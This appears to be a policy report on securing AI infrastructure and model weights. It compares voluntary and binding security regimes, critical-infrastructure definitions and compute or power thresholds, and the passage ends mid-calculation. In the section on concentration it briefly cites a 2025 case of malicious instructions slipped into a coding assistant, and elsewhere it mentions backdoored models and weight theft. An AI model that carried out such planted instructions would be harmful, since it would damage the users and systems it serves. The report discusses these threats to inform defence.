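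Mitch and colleagues found three reasons why other American industries have compulsory or shared security standards, one of which is weak links. They drew on case studies, a review of published work and their 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025. They say they studied seven sets of rules but list eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defense contractors' data, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. Their later comparison leaves out the cloud program, which may explain the difference.

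The grid and payment cards are examples of weak links, since one careless power company or shop can cause trouble for many others. Another reason for rules is to prevent a catastrophe whose victims are mostly outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a plant's owner would bear only a small part of the cost of a disaster. The last reason is to protect sensitive data, such as medical records or military secrets. When the government sets terms for contractors that handle its secrets, it is acting as a careful customer, which it can do even if the market has not failed.

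All three reasons could apply to AI. A stolen model could harm outsiders, a country could lose its lead because of one developer's weakness, and government agencies increasingly use commercial models for sensitive work. But the study can't show how often voluntary security works, because it looked only at industries where someone had already decided that the market was not enough. That excludes any industry that protected itself well and never needed a regime. Mitch and colleagues also interviewed few current employees of AI companies, and found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security.

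### What happened when others tried voluntary rules

The longest trial of voluntary measures was on the North American electric grid. In 1965, as Mitch and colleagues recount, a power failure in Ontario left over 30 million people without electricity in Canada and the northeastern United States. US investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry created a body, now called NERC, to run them. Some power companies did not fully follow its standards, and NERC, which had no legal authority to make them comply, eventually asked Congress for help. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allowed NERC to penalize companies that broke the rules.

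The organization in charge of voluntary compliance asked for a law, which is good evidence that compliance was incomplete. It is weaker evidence that a law would have prevented the 2003 blackout. Binding standards can also be too low. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 government review which found that the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards, which the industry still drafts, did not fully cover accepted best practice.

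The voluntary years gave Congress an experienced organization and a set of written standards to build on by 2005. But reaching that point took forty years, even though everyone notices a blackout. Spies could copy model weights without anyone noticing, so a voluntary system could fail to stop them for just as long without drawing complaints.

The European Union tried voluntary measures for a shorter time with 5G mobile networks. In January 2020 it unanimously adopted a "toolbox" of recommended measures, including limits on high-risk suppliers in the core of the network and in the equipment that connects phones to it. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, gave the Commission's count in the *Speech by Commissioner Breton on the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2023). He said almost all 27 member states had given themselves the power to restrict such suppliers, but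 only ten had used it. He called this too slow.

Progress after that was modest. The German broadcaster DW later reported that 22 states had the necessary legal framework and 13 had used it. Demokraatti's *Kyberturvallisuus kiristyy EU:ssa* (2026) similarly cites a January 2026 report by the news agency AFP that fewer than half of the states had acted. Neither count measures how much equipment anyone removed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, concluded that the toolbox "didn't work on a voluntary basis" (De La Feld, *Critical infrastructure*, 2026).

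The Commission has proposed a binding law to replace the 5G advice, although in late November 2026 the EU removed a power to label whole countries as threats, according to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026). The Commission has meanwhile continued to give advice. In February 2026, EU governments and the Commission adopted a second, broader set of recommendations, the *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026). In May, the Commission again recommended that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their networks, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

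The 5G toolbox is mainly evidence about what happens when countries share a risk and each decides alone whether to pay for reducing it. It relied mostly on governments to act voluntarily, and most of those that held back already had the legal power to restrict suppliers, so it provides little evidence about whether firms follow good security advice. Allied governments that want to protect AI infrastructure together could easily hold back in the same way.

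Some countries delayed replacing the equipment partly because of the expense, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU's plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China's Huawei* (2026). A country that replaces its equipment pays the whole bill, but some of the benefit goes to neighbors whose networks and businesses depend on its networks. Its phone companies may also face costs that competitors across the border avoid. TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on 'high-risk suppliers'* reports that Virkkunen gave a level playing field as one reason for making the measures mandatory.

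### Why payment cards were different

The payment card industry created a security standard without a law. After widespread fraud, a group of companies wrote 12 requirements for anyone who handles card data, from large banks to small shops. The requirements are legally voluntary, but a shop's contracts with banks and card companies make it difficult to ignore them and keep taking cards.

Much of the loss from card fraud falls on banks and shops inside the system, so the companies that wrote the standard had a strong interest in making others follow it. Fraud also shows up quickly on customers' statements. And the card companies control the ability to accept card payments, which nearly every shop needs.

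Stolen model weights differ in all three respects. Much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, the theft could go unnoticed for years, and no group of AI developers can cut off a careless member's business. Cloud companies and chip suppliers have more of that power because they could make good security a condition of service, but they would be putting pressure on some of their largest customers.

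Even the card standard has had trouble checking compliance. Researchers tested the automated scanners that look for weaknesses in shops' systems and found that some missed known flaws. Mitch and colleagues report that, as a result, some businesses were certified despite serious security problems. High participation in a voluntary scheme is therefore not enough to show that it works.

A firm's own claim to be secure is even weaker evidence. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of these contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The contractors had a binding duty under their contracts, so even a legal obligation can work much like a voluntary one if nobody checks compliance.

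### What AI developers have promised so far

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI developers voluntarily published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

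The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, which is a more useful benchmark. At least one competitor has already committed to each of those practices, so it is hard to argue that they are all impossible. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Several companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors, which could let the whole group lower its standards.

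The scores are limited evidence about security because they cover many kinds of risk, and protecting models from theft is only one part. Stelling and colleagues also graded what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Their results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that outsiders can't rely on these documents to find out whether a developer is secure enough.

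In California the frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. A state law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The developer in the first example saves $94 million by spending less than would be best for everyone, so a single $1 million fine would hardly change its decision. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less.

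### Whether usable standards exist

A government can't easily enforce a requirement that nobody has written down. Mitch and colleagues took 126 measures from the middle levels of RAND's security scale, SL2 to SL4, and looked for them in five sets of established standards and guidance. Several of the measures had no formal standard, including limits on how fast a model can send out data and ways to monitor who is using the weights.

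Some of the technology is unproven too. Confidential computing, for example, keeps model weights in a protected part of the chip while the chip uses them. Manufacturers build it into new AI chips, but as of 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training, which may soon involve millions of chips in one data center.

Protection against tampering is further behind. Banerjee and Aarne found no counterpart to RAND's scale that covers keeping a model free of hidden changes. They recommend that NIST develop voluntary guidance first. That order is sensible because, if a rule only required models to be free of backdoors, neither developers nor inspectors would know how to judge compliance.

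The missing standards are a reason to keep some measures voluntary for now, but not all. Companies have used multifactor authentication for years, and an inspector can check for it in an afternoon. A duty to report a theft needs even less technical agreement. A government could make both measures binding while continuing to test newer ones.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary measures can fairly point out that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves. A developer that loses its weights may lose hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of work, and a data center that keeps failing will lose its customers. The leading developers also have plenty of money and many skilled engineers. Banerjee and Aarne agree that the market does a good job of keeping AI services running, because customers notice outages and leave.

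This is a good argument against detailed rules for ordinary outages. It is less convincing for weight theft, where the company may bear only a small part of the total loss. The developer in the Gordon–Loeb example spends $53 million, exactly what its own interests justify, and still leaves other people with most of the risk. Heavy spending on security therefore doesn't show that a company is spending enough.

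The argument from immature standards also has some historical support, because regulators can write a rule and then fail to keep it up to date. A 2020 government review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plant operators said the guidance no longer applied to them. AI data centers change far faster than chemical plants, so rules for them could become outdated sooner.

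A law can avoid some of this by requiring a result and letting firms choose the method. The chemical plant rules did this with 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling who can enter. On a university campus, locking the building that holds the chemicals may work better than fencing the grounds, and a rule that only sets the goal allows for that. Inspectors have more work under such a rule, because they have to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough. Old guidance remains a danger under either approach.

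Binding rules can also favor large firms. Many companies with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that security requirements made it hard to enter defense contracting, and small medical practices struggled to complete the risk assessments required under health privacy rules. Compliance that costs $5 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue at a firm with $1 billion in sales and 50% at a firm with $10 million. Heavy requirements could also slow American developers while foreign competitors operated without them.

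A rule for the few companies that train frontier models would avoid most of the harm to small firms, which already can't afford to train them. The objection is much stronger for rules that cover small data centers or parts suppliers. For these businesses, a government may do better to offer free advice and testing, or to pay some of the cost, before it threatens penalties. The worry about foreign competition is harder to answer because security takes time and money, but a developer that moves quickly and then loses its model to a rival also loses much of its lead.

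The hardest objection to answer is that people who decline a voluntary measure may disagree about the risk. EU member states have long insisted on judging their own national security. An adviser to the EU's highest court recently supported them, and several states have asked whether the EU has the power to pass the proposed law, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Huawei argues that excluding suppliers because of their country of origin, without factual evidence or technical standards, is unfair and breaks trade rules. AI experts also disagree about risk. In 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed fears of catastrophe from advanced AI as "preposterously ridiculous".

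Breton's count of ten states can't settle this disagreement, because the states that had not acted could include both governments that thought Huawei equipment was safe and governments that thought it was dangerous but too expensive to replace. Their purchases would help distinguish the two. A government worried mainly about replacement costs would probably let its phone companies keep their old equipment but stop them from buying more, while one that saw no danger would let them continue buying it. The same check would work for AI companies that ignore security advice. If they buy safer equipment for new data centers but leave the old ones alone, the obstacle is probably cost, and a long deadline or a subsidy may be enough. If they keep buying the equipment that officials warn about, officials should first show them as much of the evidence as they can. Companies that still disagree may be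 right, but they shouldn't make the decision alone if most of the harm would fall on other people.

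## Deciding which assets are critical

No government can inspect every server room, so officials have to choose which assets matter most. *Critical Infrastructure* (Humphreys, 2026), by an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes how the United States has struggled to do this. Between 2003 and 2006, the Department of Homeland Security's database of important assets grew from 160 entries to 77,069. Auditors found petting zoos and water parks in it alongside nuclear plants and dams. States also counted assets differently. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations one by one.

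The department later kept a separate shortlist based on four consequences of losing an asset: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the shortlist had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. Officials and companies told auditors it was of little use, partly because the department considered assets one at a time. If the threshold were a $1 billion loss, for example, 40 data centers that would each lose $100 million in an outage would all miss the list, even if they shared a cooling controller that could stop them all at once and cost $4 billion.

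### Seven criteria and three kinds of asset

Governments word their criteria differently, but seven come up often. The table applies them to a site that trains models, a data center that runs finished models for users, and a stored model.

| Criterion | Training site | Data center that serves users | Stored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Few at first, since existing models keep working | Possibly millions within minutes | None if one copy is lost; potentially anyone if a hostile state steals one |
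| Economic loss | Idle chips and a delayed product | Customers' lost business, which grows by the hour | The developer's lead, plus any external harm |
| Defense use | Matters mainly for future systems | High if military work runs there | High if the armed forces rely on the model or an enemy could use it |
| Lack of substitutes | Severe for the largest training runs | Depends on spare capacity elsewhere | Not a problem if backups exist |
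| Dependence of other sectors | Low in the short run | High if hospitals, banks or utilities need the service | High if many services use the same model |
| Concentration in few sites | High for frontier training | Varies; separate sites may share a substation | One flaw can reach every service built on the model |
| Speed of recovery | Work resumes from a checkpoint once the site is repaired | Minutes if work can move; months if major equipment is destroyed | Quick from a backup; impossible after a theft |

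The number of people who use a service is easy to count but doesn't measure how much they depend on it. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses of AI, in which the system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. Governments should give those uses more weight than a hospital's use of AI to draft letters, which staff could write themselves during a day-long outage.

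Official inventories can also miss AI tools that staff use without approval. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. All but one organization reported such use. The researchers found no sign of it in safety-critical work, so an outage of these tools would probably have been more of a nuisance than a danger.

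Whether an asset has a substitute depends on how much spare capacity the rest of the market has. The American Security Project puts data-center vacancy at about 1%. Suppose a region has 20 data centers of equal size, each 1% vacant, and one fails. The other 19 could take over only 19% of its work. If it served 10 million people, about 8 million would lose service until someone repaired it. At 10% vacancy, the others could take over everything. These estimates are optimistic, because vacant space may have no chips in it.

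Concentration can be hard to see on a map. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that traffic from scattered data centers passes through a few exchange points, and that fiber and power lines often follow the same route. Software can be concentrated too. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error in the instructions kept them from doing damage.

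Recovery can be slow even when the servers survive. Large power transformers can take months or years to replace, and according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. Losing as little as 0.1% of the data packets moving between chips can stall a training run, but the developer can usually restart it from a saved checkpoint.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a training site and a serving data center each contain $5 billion of chips that last five years. Stopping the training site for a day wastes about $2.7 million of the chips' useful life. If the serving data center supports 10,000 businesses that each lose $5,000 an hour when it is down, a day's outage costs them $1.2 billion. Losing one copy of a stored model costs almost nothing if the developer has others, but the theft in the Gordon–Loeb example did $10 billion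 of harm to the developer and everyone else combined. The stored model therefore moves from least to most critical of the three when officials rank assets by the harm from theft instead of the harm from disruption.

Averaging the scores would hide this. If officials scored the stored model 10 out of 10 on two criteria and 1 on the other five, it would average 3.6 and rank below a data center that scored 5 on all seven. It makes more sense to treat an asset as critical if it has an extreme score on any one criterion. Both kinds of site may hold copies of the model, so even a small building whose failure nobody would notice can be critical.

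### How three legal systems define it

Congress wrote the main US definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 2001. The U.S. Code defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

This wording suits a power station better than a stored model. After a theft, the developer's copy of the model still works as well as before, so nothing has been incapacitated or destroyed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later published a list of 55 national critical functions, such as distributing electricity and conducting elections. Its definition refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which covers tampering but still doesn't clearly cover theft.

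The European Union has two tests, both from 2022. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a member state identifies a company as a critical entity if the company provides an essential service and has its infrastructure in that state, and if an incident would have "significant disruptive effects" on essential services. Governments must consider six factors: the number of users, other sectors' dependence, the severity and duration of the harm, the company's market share, the area affected and the available alternatives. These factors overlap heavily with the seven criteria above, although the directive does not list defense use separately.

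The NIS 2 directive instead identifies most essential entities by industry and size. A large company that sells data-center services normally qualifies, while a medium-sized one is usually an "important" entity under lighter supervision. This saves governments from judging each company, but it can miss a crucial training site. The directive's preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, and a developer could train its best model in one of these.

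Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, an asset is critical if it belongs to a class set out in the law or if the responsible minister declares it critical. A data center can qualify if it mainly provides commercial storage or processing to government, or handles business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues explain that the act covers 11 sectors and requires registration, cyber incident reports and a risk-management program.

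The minister can then declare a critical asset to be a "system of national significance". The minister must consider the consequences for Australia's social or economic stability, defense and national security, along with any known links to other critical assets. Once an asset is declared, the government can require more of its operator, including response plans, security exercises and vulnerability assessments. The declarations are private so that attackers don't get a list of the best targets.

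| Legal test | Who decides | What has to go wrong | Would theft of a model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure | The president names sectors; agencies identify assets and firms | Incapacity or destruction | Not clearly |
| EU critical entity | Each member state | Significant disruption of essential services | Probably not by itself |
| EU essential entity | Mostly automatic | Nothing; industry and size usually decide | It does not affect who is covered, but covered firms must protect their data |
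| Australian system of national significance | The minister | A hazard with serious national consequences, including loss of confidentiality | Yes, if the asset holding it is already critical |

Australia's approach fits the threat of weight theft best, because its definition of an impact includes harm to the confidentiality of stored information. It also lets the government place light duties on many assets and heavier ones on a few. But a developer's private training site might not pass the first step unless the minister individually declared it critical.

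The United States has something similar to the second step. National Security Memorandum 22, a 2024 presidential directive, required CISA to identify "Systemically Important Entities", whose failure could cause cascading national harm. Humphreys notes that the memorandum did not specify a method for choosing them.

### The dispute over a seventeenth sector

The memorandum recognizes 16 critical sectors, including communications and information technology, but none specifically for AI or data centers. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that in April 2026 a House subcommittee considered adding one for data centers. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, had recommended it. In his written testimony, Montgomery (2026) also described data centers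 as part of the communications and information technology sectors, so the dispute is largely about what a separate label would add.

The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. It also wants more money and staff for the agency, and federal baselines for physical and cyber security. It is mainly worried about outages. Different agencies oversee water, power, communications and data-center security, so it wants a permanent body to coordinate them. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, similarly told Bloomberg Government that an attack on a water system or substation could stop a data center that other critical sectors rely on.

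Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a broader AI sector in August 2026 that would include developers and their model weights, data centers, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. This would cover a model stored in a developer's office, which a sector limited to data centers might miss. But it would also put a chip factory and a chatbot company in the same sector, although they face very different threats.

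CISA has proposed four conditions for a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must provide common functions, disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must benefit from coordination. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets all four, unlike space systems and the bioeconomy, which the government considered and left out in 2024. It says regulators already oversaw much of the space industry, while no comparable authority covers AI.

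The comparison with space is weaker than it looks. Officials said they rejected a space sector because space systems were already part of many other sectors. The same is true of AI, and the paper gives examples from finance, energy and government. Its better argument is that existing sector agencies may not know how to handle stolen weights and poisoned training data, which are unusual risks.

Designation would bring a lead agency, a place in national risk planning and a formal way to share warnings. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, it would also give access to federal services, often free, including threat intelligence and help with incidents. These benefits could help firms that want to protect themselves but lack information.

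Designation would not by itself require anyone to protect model weights. Humphreys describes the partnerships across the 16 sectors as voluntary, and Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to give the executive branch power to set security baselines. The American Security Project complains that no federal rule requires background checks for staff with access to AI data centers. But it also says that few of the rules for existing critical sectors set physical security baselines for the data centers those sectors use, so designation would not close that gap without a new rule.

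Creating a separate sector would also have a limited effect on incident reporting. A 2022 law required CISA to write reporting rules for critical infrastructure, and the agency's 2024 proposal would cover companies above a certain size in any existing sector. Large data-center operators would probably have to report as information technology or communications companies even without a separate sector. Creating one would make it easier for CISA to tailor the reports, for example by asking whether an intruder reached stored model weights.

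Opponents question both the value of the label and the government's ability to act on it. Auburn University (2025) argued that the United States has broadened the term "critical infrastructure" over thirty years, making it less useful for setting priorities. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an expert named Krell complained that the government keeps naming things critical without creating the means to protect them. The Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure companies in March 2025, and it also proposed cuts to existing partnerships.

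Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official whom CyberScoop interviewed, expects agencies to fight over who would lead an AI sector, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, said the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. Hayden still expects the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector, and Kolasky expects the same for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

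The government could start smaller by adding the few developers of frontier models to existing sectors, which would test whether coordination helps before it decides the boundaries of a whole sector. Hayden said CISA's director can already add individual companies this way under ANCHOR-CI, a program that the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026. The program also lets CISA quickly convene companies about an emerging threat. Kolasky cautioned that it is still unclear whether the program will work better than the arrangements it replaced.

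### How a court rejected a loose definition

A vague definition of "critical" does more damage once a binding rule depends on it. In 2022 the FCC stopped authorizing new video equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese-owned camera makers, for several security-related purposes, including the physical surveillance of critical infrastructure. The FCC started with the statutory definition of critical infrastructure but said that anything "connected to" the 16 sectors or the 55 national critical functions could reasonably count. The companies could not get approval for other uses until the FCC accepted a plan to keep their equipment from being used for the prohibited purposes.

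Hikvision and Dahua sued, and in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ban but struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure. The companies had argued that the definition could include coffee shops, apartment buildings, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC had not rebutted them. At the hearing, the agency's lawyers could not name any relevant infrastructure that the definition would leave out.

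The judges objected to the words "connected to" but not to the use of official lists of sectors and functions. They said the FCC had not explained why everything connected to an important sector was itself critical. They also said that, without clear guidance, the companies would struggle to write the marketing plans that the FCC required before letting them sell anything.

The FCC did not replace the definition until July 2026, when *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) adopted the statutory wording and dropped "connected to". The new guidance covers systems and assets used within the 16 sectors to provide any of the 55 functions, but only if they are vital to the country. The FCC rejected Hikvision's proposed list of ten kinds of critical systems and assets because the list left out some in communications, health care and other recognized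 sectors.

Hikvision complained that the change would make little practical difference. The new version is legally narrower, because an asset must now be vital as well as useful to a critical sector. But the guidance gives little help in deciding what is vital. A data center that hosts video games and one that stores hospital records could both belong to the information technology sector and support a listed function. Distinguishing them requires judging the consequences of losing each one, and the FCC has not said how large those consequences must be.

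Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. A rule for every asset "connected to AI infrastructure" could cover any office with a chatbot subscription. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers and enough inspectors to visit 40 a year. If the rule covered all of them, each would be inspected once every 25 years. Now suppose 300 of them support an essential service, and 60 of those do work that other sites could not take over within three days. If the rule covered only those 60, each could be inspected every 18 months.

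That test would still miss stored model weights, because their owner could restore a lost copy within hours. The rule would need a separate criterion for assets whose theft would cause grave harm, and that criterion would have to apply wherever a copy was kept. Otherwise, a developer could move its weights from one of the 60 inspected sites to a building the rule doesn't cover, where they might be easier for a spy to steal.

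## Setting tiers and numerical thresholds

Few security measures make sense for every critical asset. Vetting staff to government standards may be worth the cost at a company with a frontier model, but it could ruin a start-up whose model translates menus. Governments usually handle this by sorting assets or firms into tiers, with the heaviest duties at the top. They have to sort by a proxy for danger because a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it, and a spy can steal a checkpoint before that work is finished.

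A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as skill at designing biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this would discourage developers from investigating, since a company that never tested for the ability would never come under the law. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Regulating frontier models is partly meant to help answer these questions, so waiting for researchers to agree would mean regulating too late.

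### Four proxies

| Proxy | Where lawmakers use it | What it indicates best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | EU AI Act; California's SB-53 | How capable a model is, and so how much harm its theft could do | Small models that perform like large ones |
| Installed computing power | US chip rule of November 2026 | What a customer could train or run on rented chips | What the customer actually does with them |
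| Electrical power | The UK's cybersecurity bill | How much work would stop in an outage | Whether that work matters |
| Company size | SB-53, alongside training computation | Whether a firm can afford strong security | A small firm with a dangerous model |

A proxy that works for one threat can be useless for another. A thief may need only the one server that holds a model's weights, so a threshold in megawatts would not identify the best targets for espionage. It is a better guide to how much harm an outage would cause, because larger sites usually do more work for more people.

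The proxies can also give conflicting results for the same building. Suppose a company fills a data center with 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. The site would need 975 kilowatts, just under the UK bill's threshold of 1 megawatt. Yet a developer that used all the chips for a year could train a model with almost 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the EU's strictest rules for models begin. A 2-megawatt building full of ordinary web servers would exceed the UK threshold even though nobody could train such a model there.

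### RAND's three tiers

Mitch and colleagues sketched tiers for a hypothetical US law. Each developer would tell a government institute how many FLOPs its training runs used, what type of model they produced and where the computing power came from. A five-member board would set the thresholds, and the ones below are illustrations.

| Tier | Training computation | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Write a security plan that meets detailed requirements and also achieves broader goals for stopping nation-states; undergo regular audits and government attack tests; report continuously |
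| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOPs | Write a security plan that meets the baseline requirements; undergo a yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Below 10²³ FLOPs | Register models; meet the baseline requirements; certify its own compliance |

The baseline would be roughly SL3 on RAND's security scale, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Tier 1's broader goals would be around SL3 to SL4, so even this strictest tier would not be meant to stop a leading cyber power's top-priority operations.

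Tier 2 is so wide that developers would have the same duties for a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs as for one trained with 9 × 10²⁵, which is 900 times as much computation. Tier 3 has no lower limit. A student who trained a model on one H100 for a week, at 40% of the chip's top speed, would use about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. On a literal reading of the table, the student would have to register the model and defend it against crime syndicates. Mitch and colleagues describe the law elsewhere as covering only high-risk models, so Tier 3 would need a lower limit in practice.

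For developers that sell to federal agencies, one proposal would base the security tier on the sensitivity of the data that agencies give the model. Personnel records would require SL1 to SL3, law-enforcement data SL4, and Secret or Top Secret data SL5. This avoids arguments about FLOPs, and it would protect a small model that helps to plan military operations. But developers may not be able to meet SL5 yet, so intelligence agencies might have to wait or accept weaker security. The proposal also would not assign a tier to a powerful model that no agency used.

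### The limits lawmakers have chosen

| Law | Threshold | Main security duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOPs in training | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately; report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Act's timetable lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026 |
| California's SB-53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
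| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 megawatt for most data centers; 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner | Manage security risks and report incidents | Still before Parliament in October 2026 |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would come under the EU's strictest rules but not California's. The EU's threshold is less rigid. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it, for example because many businesses use that model. This flexibility reduces the harm from a badly chosen number, but makes it harder for developers to predict which rules will apply to them.

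The EU sets a lower threshold than RAND's Tier 1 but is vaguer about how much security it expects. The Act requires "adequate" protection without specifying which attackers that protection must stop. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, developers should prepare for insiders and non-state outsiders, but they largely decide for themselves which other attackers to expect. A developer could read this as a duty to resist foreign intelligence services or as something much weaker.

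SB-53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government secretly copied a model, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

The UK bill is mainly about keeping services running. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that its thresholds are based on the power rating of the computing equipment. The 10-megawatt threshold for private sites would cover a developer's large training center, which the EU's NIS 2 directive could miss. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* adds that regulators could also designate individual critical suppliers, so they could reach a small company that many large ones depend on. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that by the autumn the bill was at report stage in the House of Lords, one of its last steps. On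 October 19, the government proposed an amendment on learning from AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Lawmakers can check whether inspectors could manage the workload a threshold creates by counting the sites it covers. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers will need licenses under a law its parliament passed in October.

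### The American limit on rented chips

The US chip rule of November 16, 2026 sets its limit by installed computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't lawfully buy. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or one of more than 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

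Data centers can't avoid the limit simply by dividing chips among several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as a single pool. BIS also considers who the customer is working for. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power can count toward the limit.

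Suppliers gain little by not asking who a data center's customers are. They must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center that starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies after delivery also needs permission.

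Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule leaves unclear what happens to a center that applies but has no license by then. BIS will accept comments on the rule until January 19.

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has no 12-million-TPP minimum. It depends on the destination, so even a small shipment of advanced chips to a local company will usually need a license. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries that now face such a requirement. BIS chose the five countries above because it judges that chips sent there are more likely than normal to be diverted, a risk that TPP does not measure.

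The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The Biden administration had published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and BIS had declined to enforce it since May of that year. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement with caps on computing power for many countries. The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

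One exception in the old rule let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new limit "notably low" by comparison. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the old limit covered a single year's deliveries, so a customer could have accumulated more than 80 million TPP in three years. The new limit applies to all the computing power that restricted companies can use at a site. WilmerHale also doubts that existing law gives BIS authority for every part of the new rule.

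### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS has not translated the limit into chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) has. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit.

TPP combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. Training often uses 16-bit operations, and an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them a second (15,832 / 16 is roughly 990 trillion). Real training runs waste much of this, partly because chips wait for data from one another. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, then in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

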